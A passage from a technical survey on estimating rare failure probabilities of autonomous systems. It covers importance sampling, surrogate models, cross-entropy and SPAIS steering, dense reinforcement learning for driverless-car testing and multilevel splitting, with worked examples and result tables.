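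Uesato and colleagues take the low scatter in the guided method's estimates as a sign of good coverage, because any group of failures it rarely sampled would carry very large weights when it did appear. Low scatter alone can mislead, as it did in the toy walk with the proposal that only steps up. Their comparison with 5 million plain driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs is better evidence, but testers of expensive systems have no such reference.

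The same estimates can help a developer decide which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In the plain Monte Carlo test, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The version chosen by the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the best.

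### Later work with training logs

Work that began with these 2018 experiments has since examined the method's main assumption and its search procedure.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well failures recorded during training predict the final agent's failures. They reran the final agents on about 20,000 logged situations from three tasks (parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and driving a track by camera). In parking, only 2% of all outcomes changed, but 71 of the roughly 118 recorded failures, about 60%, now ended safely. The share was similar for the humanoid and about 38% for driving. Learning is only one cause of these changes, since agents act partly at random during training and the humanoid and driving simulators are not deterministic. Whatever the cause, a single recorded failure does not reliably predict whether the final agent will fail from the same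 start.

A score built from such data can still be useful. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained classifiers on similar logs for the same three tasks. Only 24% of the situations their parking classifier flagged were recorded failures, and it caught only 17% of all recorded failures. Yet when they used it in the search procedure of Uesato and colleagues, 13 of 100 selected situations made the final agent fail, compared with 1 of 100 random ones.

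Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, alters a situation step by step to raise its score. It usually starts from a recorded failure and changes the input that most affects the score. One version uses *hill climbing*, which keeps the best of several small changes. Another uses a *genetic algorithm*, which also recombines parts of different situations. The table shows the average number of failures among 100 selected situations.

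| Task | Highest-scoring random situation | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Driving | 5 | 11 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made variety an explicit goal by also rewarding each candidate for its distance from situations already selected. Their tool found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in driving and up to 40% more in parking. Each cluster of similar trajectories counted as one distinct failure.

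The genetic algorithm's large counts may overstate how many new failures it found, because a search that starts from recorded failures can return them unchanged. When Xu and colleagues combined a genetic algorithm with their own score on the driving task, it produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33 were exact copies from the log. When they counted only new failures, picking the highest-scoring random situations, much as Uesato and colleagues had done, was clearly the best search for driving and as good as any for the humanoid, but hill climbing was better for parking. Searches that alter situations to maximise a score also no longer sample from the known proposal q, so they find failures to repair but provide no importance weights for estimating μ.

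Other work gets more information out of each logged run. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents in easier surroundings, which left only 17 usable failures for parking and 13 for driving. They then trained a network to predict how close a run had come to failing, using measures such as how far the car had strayed from the centre of the track, so every safe run also provided some information. Hill climbing on this score from random starts found 10 failures per 100 situations in driving and 12 for the humanoid, compared with 3 for the classifier in each case. The two methods did not differ in parking.

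Xu and colleagues use every step of the logged runs. They train a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current one, along with the action the agent would take, the chance that the run ends and the chance that it ends in failure. To score a situation, they generate several imagined runs and average

Σ P(run ends at step t) · P(failure, if it ends at t)

over them, with the sum running over the steps of each run. With ten such models combined and the best search for each task, 50 real runs uncovered 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing scores led to 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the humanoid difference could be due to chance. Each model took between 20 minutes and an hour to train, compared with less than 10 minutes for a simple network.

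Imagined runs improved the ranking most where the outcome depends on a long interaction. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but scored situations without imagined runs, ranking quality fell by more than half in driving but hardly changed for the humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it falls. Their final agents failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of ordinary situations, more than a thousand times as often as the median humanoid of 2018. The results therefore show better ranking, but not at the lower failure rates that Uesato and colleagues designed their method for.

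### Learning from other systems

The weaker version need not be an earlier stage of the same agent. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at the driverless-car company Waymo (*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, 2022) trained a score on simulated drives by several driving programs under development. They used 5,600 collisions and near-misses, and 80,000 safe cases, a small fraction of the safe cases available. They then used the score, without retraining it, to choose training data for a program of a substantially different design. Training on 10% of the data, weighted towards difficult situations, led to 15% fewer collisions than training on all of it. This supports the idea that situations have a difficulty, g(x), that different systems share. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how well the program drove, not how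 well the score predicted its failures.

Reusing what was learned about one system can also make it harder to learn about another. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a program to learn which pedestrian movements cause a collision with a simulated car that has a blind spot. In one series of cars, the blind spot shrinks from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions, as if a developer were improving the car. In another, nine cars of similar ability have blind spots of different widths and directions, so movements that cause a collision with one car may not do so with the next. A program that continued training from the solution for an earlier car often ended up worse than one trained from scratch.

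One method combines the old solutions with a new one, using weights that depend on the state, so the program can learn to ignore an old solution in states where it is misleading. For cars that differ greatly, the program also learns to transform the old solutions before reusing them. This can reduce training and improve the final result.

Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the method of Uesato and colleagues scores only the starting situation, so it does not apply to problems like their own, in which the tester chooses a disturbance at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) likewise says that methods of this kind are typically limited to a few inputs and tend to become intractable over long runs.

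### Letting a model choose the next simulation

Sometimes there is no weaker version of the system to learn from, for example when a supplier delivers only the finished product. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues use only runs of the system under test. They fit a *surrogate*, a model that takes little compute and stands in for the simulator. After every three runs, they refit it and use it to choose the next three.

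Moss and colleagues use a *Gaussian process* as their surrogate. It predicts the result at an untested point from the results at tested points nearby, with a standard deviation that grows with the distance from them. How much a result influences predictions elsewhere depends on an assumed correlation between points, here exp(−d/ℓ) for two points a distance d apart. With their setting of ℓ ≈ 0.9, the correlation is 0.33 at a distance of 1 and 0.04 at a distance of 3. Since a run can only fail or not, they fit the model on a log-odds scale and convert its predictions back to probabilities. This gives a predicted failure probability f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x) for every x.

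Each round selects one test by each of three criteria, where t is the number of the round and α and λ are constants:

- Exploration picks the point with the largest σ̂(x)·p(x)^(1/αt), where the model is most uncertain.
- Boundary refinement picks the point with the largest (f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x))·p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) is greatest at f̂ = 1/2, on the predicted border between safety and failure.
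- Failure sampling draws a random point from the region where the model predicts failure, favouring points that are common in operation.

As t grows, the exponent 1/αt shrinks, so p(x)^(1/αt) approaches 1. Early rounds therefore concentrate on common situations, while later rounds also cover rare ones.

To estimate μ for a system that always gives the same outcome from the same input, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two inputs and compute

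μ ≈ Σ p(x)·1[f̂(x) ≥ 1/2] / Σ p(x).

The estimate μ is the share of the nominal probability that falls where the surrogate predicts failure. Computing it requires no further runs, but it uses the surrogate's predictions in place of real outcomes. If the surrogate wrongly marks a failure region as safe, μ omits that region and weighting cannot correct the error, whereas the weights in Uesato and colleagues' method correct for a poor score on average. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues use a weighted average of the observed results instead.

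### Tests on known problems and a runway detector

Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems with two inputs and a known μ. With 999 runs, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%, compared with 26%, 17% and 5% when they fitted the same Gaussian process to points chosen uniformly at random. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from choosing the runs well, although on the third problem a regular grid did almost as well, with an error of 0.3%.

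They also tested the criteria separately on the second problem, which has two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each test had 90 runs.

| Criteria used | Runs that failed | Error in μ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement alone can keep tracing the edge of one region without discovering the other. Failure sampling found by far the most failures but estimated the failure probability poorly. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as the full method, which combines all three criteria, with an error of 4.4% compared with 3.6%. However, the most likely failure it found was about an eighth as likely as the one the full method found.

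The practical case was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing, part of an autonomous cargo aircraft that the company Xwing was developing. A flight simulator generated the images. The two inputs were the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, whereas plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures. The estimate of μ stabilized after roughly 400 runs and ended at 0.0058, or one miss in about 170 images. The true value is unknown, and Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approaches. Xwing was using the results as supplementary evidence in its application for US Federal Aviation Administration certification.

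Failures are not especially rare at a rate of 0.0058, and plain Monte Carlo would reach a 10% relative error in about 17,000 runs. The experiment therefore shows a useful reduction in runs but gives little evidence about performance at failure rates near one in a million.

### Surrogates for measured outcomes

Many simulations report a quantity, such as the stress in a beam or the smallest gap between two cars, and define failure as that quantity crossing a threshold. A surrogate model of the quantity learns from safe runs too, because a run that nearly fails shows that the threshold is near. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) calls Gaussian processes the predominant choice of surrogate. It also uses deep Gaussian processes, which are more flexible.

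Recent methods mostly try to run fewer real simulations. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) builds on the same loop of fitting a Gaussian process, using it to choose where to run the next simulation, and refitting it until the simulation limit is reached. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) adds detailed local models in a narrow zone around the boundary between safety and failure, where a small prediction error can change the predicted outcome from one to the other.

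*Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) covers a method that proposes several simulations at once so that they can run in parallel. It also derives an interval for μ, assuming the simulation behaves like a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to a measure of how critical each driving scenario was and uses the fit to propose the next scenario for a detailed vehicle simulator.

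### Costs and assumptions

The methods of 2018 and 2023 suit different situations.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Moss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed before testing | 150,000 to 200,000 logged runs of weaker versions | None |
| Inputs that vary | 12 for driving, a whole body pose for the humanoid | 2 for the runway detector |
| Runs of the final system to estimate μ | 750 and 15,000 | 999 |
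| Fitting the model | Once, in 5 to 70 minutes | After every three runs |
| Main assumption | The final agent fails where weaker versions did | Similar inputs lead to similar outcomes |
| Effect on μ if the assumption is wrong | More noise | Possible bias |

The numbers of runs are not directly comparable, because the humanoid's failures were hundreds of times rarer than the runway detector's and the accuracy targets differed. Whoever trained the system already has the logs, but an outside tester would have to ask for them or run weaker versions of the system.

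The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 multiplies it by a thousand. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At 500 points per input, two inputs need 250,000 points, three need 125 million, and the 24 inputs of the parking task would need about 6 × 10^64. Moss and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with adaptive importance sampling in such cases, but they demonstrate the method on no more than two inputs.

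In their comparison of scores, Xu and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the training logs of their three tasks, which have 24 to 47 inputs. It ranked situations about as well as a simple neural network did, but worse than the world model. They did not use it to choose runs, so this was not a test of the full method. The result suggests that a Gaussian process can still produce a useful ranking with dozens of inputs, and that mapping the failure boundary closely enough to read μ from it is harder.

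## Steering simulations toward failure and correcting for it

A tester who chooses only the starting situation cannot influence the run after it starts. In the crosswalk example, much of the danger arises later, when the pedestrian changes pace or a sensor error comes at a bad moment. The tester can make such moments more common by altering the random disturbances during the run, but a run of 100 steps with five disturbances per step has 500 in total. A proposal distribution for the whole run would have to describe how all 500 depend on one another.

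Choosing the disturbances one step at a time is easier. At each step, the tester reads the current state s and draws the disturbance x from a proposal q(x | s) instead of the nominal distribution p(x | s). For the crosswalk, the proposal is a rule that takes the eight numbers describing the state and returns a distribution over five inputs. The same rule applies at every step, however long the run is.

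### The weight of a steered run

The nominal probability of a trajectory is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state, the probability of each disturbance, and the probability of whatever the simulator and the system under test do in response. Steering changes only the probabilities of the disturbances. In the importance weight, p/q, all the other factors cancel, which leaves

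w(τ) = Π p(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t),

where the product runs over the steps t of the run. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) show that this holds even if the system's own decisions are random. The tester needs no formula for those decisions or for the simulator's physics, only the two probabilities of each disturbance, so the method works on a black-box system.

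### The ideal steering rule

The best proposal multiplies the nominal probability of each disturbance by the factor by which that disturbance changes the failure probability:

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · f(s′) / f(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to. These probabilities add up to 1 because, by the recursion for f, the sum of p(x | s) f(s′) over all disturbances is f(s). A disturbance that leads to a safe end has f(s′) = 0, so the rule never selects it, and every run that ends must end in failure.

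The weights are equally simple. Each step contributes p/q* = f(s)/f(s′), and in the product each intermediate value appears once above the line and once below it:

w = f(s₀)/f(s₁) · f(s₁)/f(s₂) · … · f(s_(T−1))/f(s_T) = f(s₀)/f(s_T) = f(s₀),

since f is 1 at the failure state s_T. Every run from s₀ therefore has the weight f(s₀), and a single run gives the exact failure probability.

In the toy walk, f(6) is 2.35 times f(5), so the chance of stepping up from position 5 rises from 0.3 to about 0.71.

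| Position | Nominal chance of stepping up | Ideal chance of stepping up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

Every run from position 1 then reaches position 10, with weight f(1) ≈ 0.00028. The hand-made proposal that swaps the two probabilities steps up with probability 0.7 everywhere. It is close to ideal except near position 0, where it loses 43% of its runs, so it needs about 75 runs instead of one.

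The rule assumes that the disturbance fully determines the next state. Corso and colleagues note in their 2022 work on rare events that this assumption is common in safety testing but not always true. The rule is also circular, because applying it requires f at every state, including f(s₀), the number the test is supposed to produce.

An approximate f is still useful, because the weights correct for its errors. Suppose a tester has solved a weaker version of the walk, which steps up with probability 0.4, and uses those scores in the rule, rescaling the probabilities at each position to sum to 1. Every run still fails, but the weights now vary, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 335 runs. These runs are long, averaging about 59 steps, but the total computation is still about 1/45 of that for plain Monte Carlo. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate the rule when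 no such scores exist.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* searches a family of proposals with adjustable parameters for the member q closest to the ideal proposal q*. It measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(q*/q) over runs drawn from q*. This average is very large when q hardly ever produces a kind of failure that q* produces often, so in principle the search favours proposals that cover every failure mode.

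The tester has no runs from q* and at first has no failures at all. The method therefore begins with an easier target and raises it in rounds, using a measure of how close each run came to failing:

1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current proposal and record their importance weights.
2. Set a temporary threshold that a fixed fraction of the batch meets, such as the worst tenth, but never make it stricter than the real failure criterion.
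3. Choose the proposal that maximises Σ w · log q(τ) over the runs that meet the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold equals the real criterion and the proposal settles.

For the toy walk, suppose the only adjustable number is u, the probability of stepping up, which is the same at every position. Step 3 then sets u to the weighted share of upward steps in the selected runs. If the batches are large enough to make random variation negligible, and the threshold is set so that at least a tenth of the runs reach it, the method proceeds as follows.

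| Round | u during the round | Threshold (position reached) | New u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 10 | 0.74 |

With u at 0.74, about 65% of runs from position 1 fail, and 76 runs give a relative error of 10%. The method has produced a proposal practically as good as the hand-made one without requiring f to be known.

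### Proposals that depend on the state

One number is enough for the walk because it can fail in only one direction. A pendulum that a controller holds upright can fall left or right. Constantly pushing it left produces only falls to the left, while pushing it in whichever direction it is currently leaning produces falls in both directions.

Corso and colleagues extend the cross-entropy method to such rules in two ways. In their *policy-gradient* method, a neural network takes the state and returns a distribution over disturbances. After each batch, training raises the probability of every disturbance in the runs that met the threshold, in proportion to each run's importance weight. In their *value-based* method, a network estimates the probability of failure after each possible disturbance. It learns from single steps by making the estimate for one state agree with the estimates for the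 states that follow, as the recursion for f requires. The ideal rule then turns these estimates into a proposal.

They tested both methods on a pendulum disturbed by random torques for 20 steps. The pendulum falls in about one of every 51,000 runs, so plain Monte Carlo would produce about one failure in the 50,000 runs allowed per trial. They also tried using two or four proposals together. The table shows the average absolute error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true μ.

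| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Value-based | 56% | 30% | 34% |

The policy-gradient estimates with one proposal were on average 51% too low and varied by only about 2 percentage points between trials. The network had learned to push the pendulum over on only one side, which accounts for about half of all falls. Its output was a bell curve, which has a single peak and so cannot favour strong pushes in both directions from the upright position. When the torque could take only five fixed values, the network could favour both, and the error with one proposal was 22%.

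As with sampling by p·f, the weights still make the estimate correct on average, but only because the very rare falls to the neglected side carry enormous weights. A set of ten trials can easily include no such falls.

When runs are drawn from several proposals, the weight of each run is its nominal probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals. A run that is improbable under the proposal that produced it gets a moderate weight if another proposal often produces such runs. After each batch, Corso and colleagues assign each run to the proposal under which it is most probable and train each proposal only on its own runs. With two proposals, the policy-gradient method learned one for each side. In the value-based method, both proposals steered runs toward both sides, probably because they were trained on a shared store of old runs.

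The pendulum has one disturbance per step. In early experiments with many disturbances per step, both of their methods failed.

### SPAIS

Delecki and colleagues address larger problems with SPAIS (State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling). It also trains a network to return a bell curve for each state, but chooses its training runs differently.

The program first softens the failure criterion. Let r measure how close a run came to failing, and let failure mean that r is at least γ. The program replaces this yes-or-no test with the smooth curve

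1 / (1 + e^(−(r − γ)/β)),

with β = 0.01. A run exactly at the threshold counts as half a failure, and one that falls short by 0.05 counts as 0.007 of a failure. Safe runs therefore give the program some indication of which direction leads to failure.

The program also keeps a fixed number of runs in memory. In every round it simulates a new candidate for each of them from the current proposal and computes a softened weight for both, which is the importance weight multiplied by the value of the curve. The candidate replaces the stored run with probability

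min(1, softened weight of the candidate / softened weight of the stored run).

This is a standard *Markov chain* sampling technique, in which each draw depends only on the one before it. Over many rounds, the stored runs come to resemble a sample of failures at their correct relative frequencies. The network then learns to make the disturbances in the stored runs more probable, counting each run equally. In SPAIS, a huge weight makes a run harder to replace, but the run cannot dominate an update as it can in the policy-gradient method.

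The softening affects only training. To estimate μ, the program applies the real failure criterion to every run it has simulated and gives each run its exact weight under the proposal that produced it.

Delecki and colleagues compared four methods on four systems, again with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. In the crosswalk test, the proposal controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's perception of the pedestrian. In the collision-avoidance test, it controls the vertical speed of an intruding aircraft. The F-16 test uses a system that pulls the fighter jet up before it hits the ground, and the proposal adds errors to the jet's measured orientation and rotation. The table gives the average error in μ, with a minus sign where the estimate was too low.

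| System | μ | Random inputs per run | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10^-5 | 20 | −39% | −54% | −41% | −4% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10^-5 | 500 | +15% | −22% | −26% | −2% |
| Collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10^-5 | 40 | +30% | −18% | −91% | −5% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10^-5 | 1,200 | +39% | +63% | −91% | +6% |

Plain Monte Carlo is correct on average, so its errors here are due to chance. Each trial contains only one to three failures, so even the average of ten trials can be well off. The policy-gradient errors for the two aircraft are more serious, because an engineer who relied on those results would think the systems were about eleven times safer than they are. The cross-entropy proposals pushed the pendulum in only one direction and favoured intruders flying below the aircraft in the collision-avoidance test, while SPAIS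 sampled both sides.

In single trials, SPAIS was typically off by 6% for the pendulum, 18% for collision avoidance and 9% for the other two. Monte Carlo would need around ten million runs to do as well on the pendulum. The collision-avoidance result is the weakest, because the cross-entropy method came fairly close there, with a typical error of 26%.

The smallest errors in these tests are uncertain. The reference value of μ for each system came from ten million Monte Carlo runs. For the pendulum, those runs produce only about 200 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of about 7%, and an average error of 4% is within that margin. Because the tests needed a Monte Carlo reference, they were also limited to failure rates of a few in 100,000, and they provide little evidence about rates near 10^-9.

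### Why weights degenerate over long runs

Every step multiplies a run's weight by another ratio. Even if each ratio is close to 1, the product over many steps can differ so much between runs that a few runs have nearly all the weight, a problem called *weight degeneracy*.

Suppose each disturbance nominally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proposal shifts the mean by 0.3, which would be hard to notice in any one step. If the disturbance at that step doesn't affect the outcome, the shift produces no additional failures but still multiplies the average squared weight of the failing runs by e^(0.3²), or about 1.09. Over 180 such steps, these factors multiply to about 11 million, and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows by roughly as much. The ideal rule avoids this problem because it leaves the disturbances at their nominal frequencies wherever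 they don't change f.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an extreme example in which a car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the one in front stops. The rear car crashes only if its camera software misses the other car in many consecutive images. Innes and Ramamoorthy tried an obvious proposal distribution, which made the software miss the car half the time throughout the run, and trained another that depends on the distance between the cars.

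| Proposal | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10^-48 |
| Misses half the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10^-44 |
| Depends on distance | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10^-15 |

The simple proposal produced more crashes, but those runs included dozens of unnecessary missed detections while the cars were still far apart. If the software normally misses 1% of images, each extra miss multiplies the run's weight by 0.02. The trained proposal left the software almost unaltered until a missed detection could cause a crash. A typical crash from the simple proposal was therefore about 10^69 times less probable under the nominal distribution than one from the trained proposal. The simple proposal's 100-run estimates were also misleadingly consistent, with a standard error over ten repetitions of only 18% of the estimate, even though the estimate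 was 33 orders of magnitude below the trained proposal's.

Degeneracy also disrupts training, because runs with comparatively tiny weights have no effect on the update even when they point toward failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy raise each weight to the power 0.1 during training, which shrinks a ratio of 10^69 between weights to about 10^7, but use the exact weights for the final estimate. They needed ten training rounds of 100 runs each.

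The estimate of 5 × 10^-15 has a standard error of 76% of its value, and nobody could check it by Monte Carlo. The model also assumes that misses in successive images are independent once a few facts about the other car, such as its type and position, are known. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model omits weather, time of day and reflections from the road. These conditions last for many images, so a long series of misses is probably far more common on real roads than in the model.

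### Steering only at critical moments

If the tester leaves the disturbance at its nominal frequencies during a step, that step multiplies the weight by 1. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test a driverless car in simulated traffic. The other vehicles normally behave as drivers do in recordings of real traffic. At critical moments, the program picks the vehicle and manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability ε that the vehicle makes this manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre's nominal probability is p_m, the weight is multiplied by p_m/ε when it happens and by (1 − p_m)/(1 − ε) when it doesn't.

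To decide which moments are critical, the program uses a *criticality measure*, an estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second that is meant to err on the high side. It also discards all uncritical steps from the network's training data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action becomes more or less probable according to the outcome that followed it. If a state has the same expected outcome v whatever the vehicles do, the average adjustment from that state is

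Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · v = v · ∇Σ π(a) = 0,

where π(a) is the probability of action a and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The sum of the probabilities is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Such steps contribute only noise, and removing them leaves the average adjustment unchanged.

Feng and colleagues first tested this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles with the goal of causing as many crashes as possible. The criticality measure discarded 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. The network learned to cause crashes when trained on the remaining steps, but made no progress when trained on all the data.

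The basic test for estimating crash rates was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed once in about 6 million runs in normal traffic and once in about 300 in the altered traffic. Reaching a 90% confidence interval of ±30% took 9.1 × 10^4 runs on average in altered traffic, compared with 1.9 × 10^8 in normal traffic. The number of runs fell by a factor of only 2,100, although crashes were 20,000 times as frequent, because the runs in altered traffic were weighted unevenly. As a result, it took about 290 crashes in altered traffic to match the accuracy that 30 crashes give in normal traffic.

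The saving was similar at a busy roundabout and about 940-fold for a 25-kilometre drive. These figures exclude the computation used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving program without retraining, so a tester can train it once and use it to test several systems. Feng and colleagues also compared the types and severity of crashes in normal and altered traffic and found that they agreed within the precision of the test, which was low because their 234 million runs in normal traffic would have contained only about 37 crashes.

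They then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the target accuracy after 156 and 117 tests, about 100,000 times fewer than testing in normal traffic would have required. For these experiments, they used simplified models of other drivers, and the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio. The experiments therefore show that the method works with a physical car, but they don't measure that car's crash rate on real roads or test its ability to detect other vehicles.

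### Why training on its own runs misled the network

Feng and colleagues found that the choice of training runs could severely bias the results. The network is trained to minimize the variance of the estimate, which means minimizing the sum of p²/q over all crashing runs. In principle, this penalizes neglecting any kind of crash, since p²/q grows as q shrinks.

In the *on-policy* version, the network learns only from runs it steered itself. A kind of crash with a very small q then hardly ever appears in the training data, so the measured performance leaves out the large penalty for neglecting it. The network can therefore improve its measured performance by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate. The crash rate in the simulated traffic rose during on-policy training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the car's true crash rate.

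The best training data for estimating a sum of p²/q over crashing runs would be runs drawn in proportion to p²/q, by the importance-sampling argument in the section on ranking. Most of these would be crashes that the current network produces too rarely, which makes training on them nearly the opposite of training on the network's own runs. This distribution isn't available in practice, so Feng and colleagues use a fixed substitute. In their *off-policy* version, the most dangerous manoeuvre has a 1% probability at each critical moment, whatever the network has learned. The estimates from this version matched those from normal traffic.

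The off-policy version still depends on the criticality measure. If the measure scores a dangerous kind of situation too low, the traffic there stays normal, and the test finds those crashes no faster than Monte Carlo would.

### Near misses

The weights apply to both near misses and crashes, and Feng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could use weighted near misses to train a car as well as test it. In a follow-up University of Michigan study, published in Nature Communications in 2026, researchers trained a car on both kinds of event. According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and the car can learn from them how to escape a dangerous situation, whereas it learns from a crash only what to avoid. Training on both improved the car's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's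 track.

Michigan Engineering doesn't specify which measure of safety improved by 90%, and the result concerns how well the car drives, not how accurately its crash rate can be estimated. But retraining a car also affects the estimate, because of what Henry Liu, who directs the track, calls the seesaw problem: fixing one weakness can create a new one. Each retrained car therefore needs a new estimate, and a proposal trained on the previous version may steer simulations toward failures that no longer occur.

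### Learning f along the way

Other methods try to learn f during the simulations and apply the ideal rule directly. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) update an estimate v(s) of f(s) after every step. They then set the probability of the latest disturbance to its nominal probability times v(next)/v(current), with a small minimum that keeps the weights bounded. For systems with a limited number of states, they prove that v converges to f and the proposal converges to the ideal one. In a small grid world with a failure rate of 0.4%, the method needed about 550 runs, compared with about 19,000 for Monte Carlo.

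For larger problems, the method approximates v with a Gaussian process, and the results are less reliable. In one left-turn test, the true crash rate was 1.7 × 10^-6. After about 1,000 runs, three quarters of simulated runs ended in a crash, but the average estimate of the crash rate over five trials was 64% too high, with a standard deviation 1.7 times the true rate. The method calculates μ from the learned v, so an error in v becomes an error in μ, whereas SPAIS computes μ from real outcomes and exact weights.

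The same test shows that standard measures of error can be misleading. In every trial, the cross-entropy method produced many crashes but estimated the probability of a crash as practically zero. Yet its overall error, which combines bias and scatter, was smaller than the other method's, because an estimate of zero can't be off by more than 100%. Xu and colleagues point out that underestimates with little scatter are dangerous because they encourage people to deploy unsafe systems.

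Chemists and physicists face a closely related problem when they simulate how a protein folds or a chemical reaction begins. Their *committor* is the probability that a system reaches one region of states before another. If the two regions are failure and a safe end, the committor is f. Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, learn it for systems that move continuously under random forces. In such systems the ideal rule takes a particularly simple form. If a small random step x follows a bell curve with variance σ², then

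f(s + x)/f(s) ≈ e^(x · d),

where d is the slope of log f at s. Multiplying a bell curve by this factor moves its mean by σ²d and leaves its width unchanged. Ideal steering is therefore an additional push in the direction in which log f rises fastest. *Stochastic optimal control*, the theory of how best to steer a randomly moving system, offers ways to learn this push.

The methods of Du and colleagues address two difficulties that also arise in testing vehicles. Long runs take a lot of computation to simulate to the end. The methods can instead stop a training run after a short fixed time, even if it has reached neither region, and use the current estimate of f at its last state in place of the outcome. Their preferred training method is also off-policy, so it can reuse old runs and learn from runs that a different process generated. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any solution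 this training settles on is the correct f, provided that the model can represent any function. Real neural networks cannot represent every function, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

They tested the methods on molecules, including a small protein in water with thousands of atoms, and learned f more accurately or in less time than earlier methods did. Vehicle simulators would be harder in some respects. A car's decision to brake can change f abruptly, and log f has no useful slope where that happens. One of their two training methods also needs derivatives of the simulator's equations, which a black-box system doesn't provide.

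## Restarting simulations that have come close to failure

Unlike steering, *multilevel splitting* leaves every disturbance at its nominal frequency. The tester sets a series of increasing danger levels, the last of which is failure. The tester then simulates a batch of runs from an ordinary start and saves the state of any run at the moment it reaches the first level. The next batch starts from copies of those states and continues with fresh random disturbances until each run reaches the second level or ends safely. The tester repeats this for each remaining level.

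If no run can fail without passing every level, the failure probability is a product:

μ = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level before it).

Each factor is much larger than μ, so a moderate number of runs is enough to estimate it. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particle transmission.

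### The toy walk in three stages

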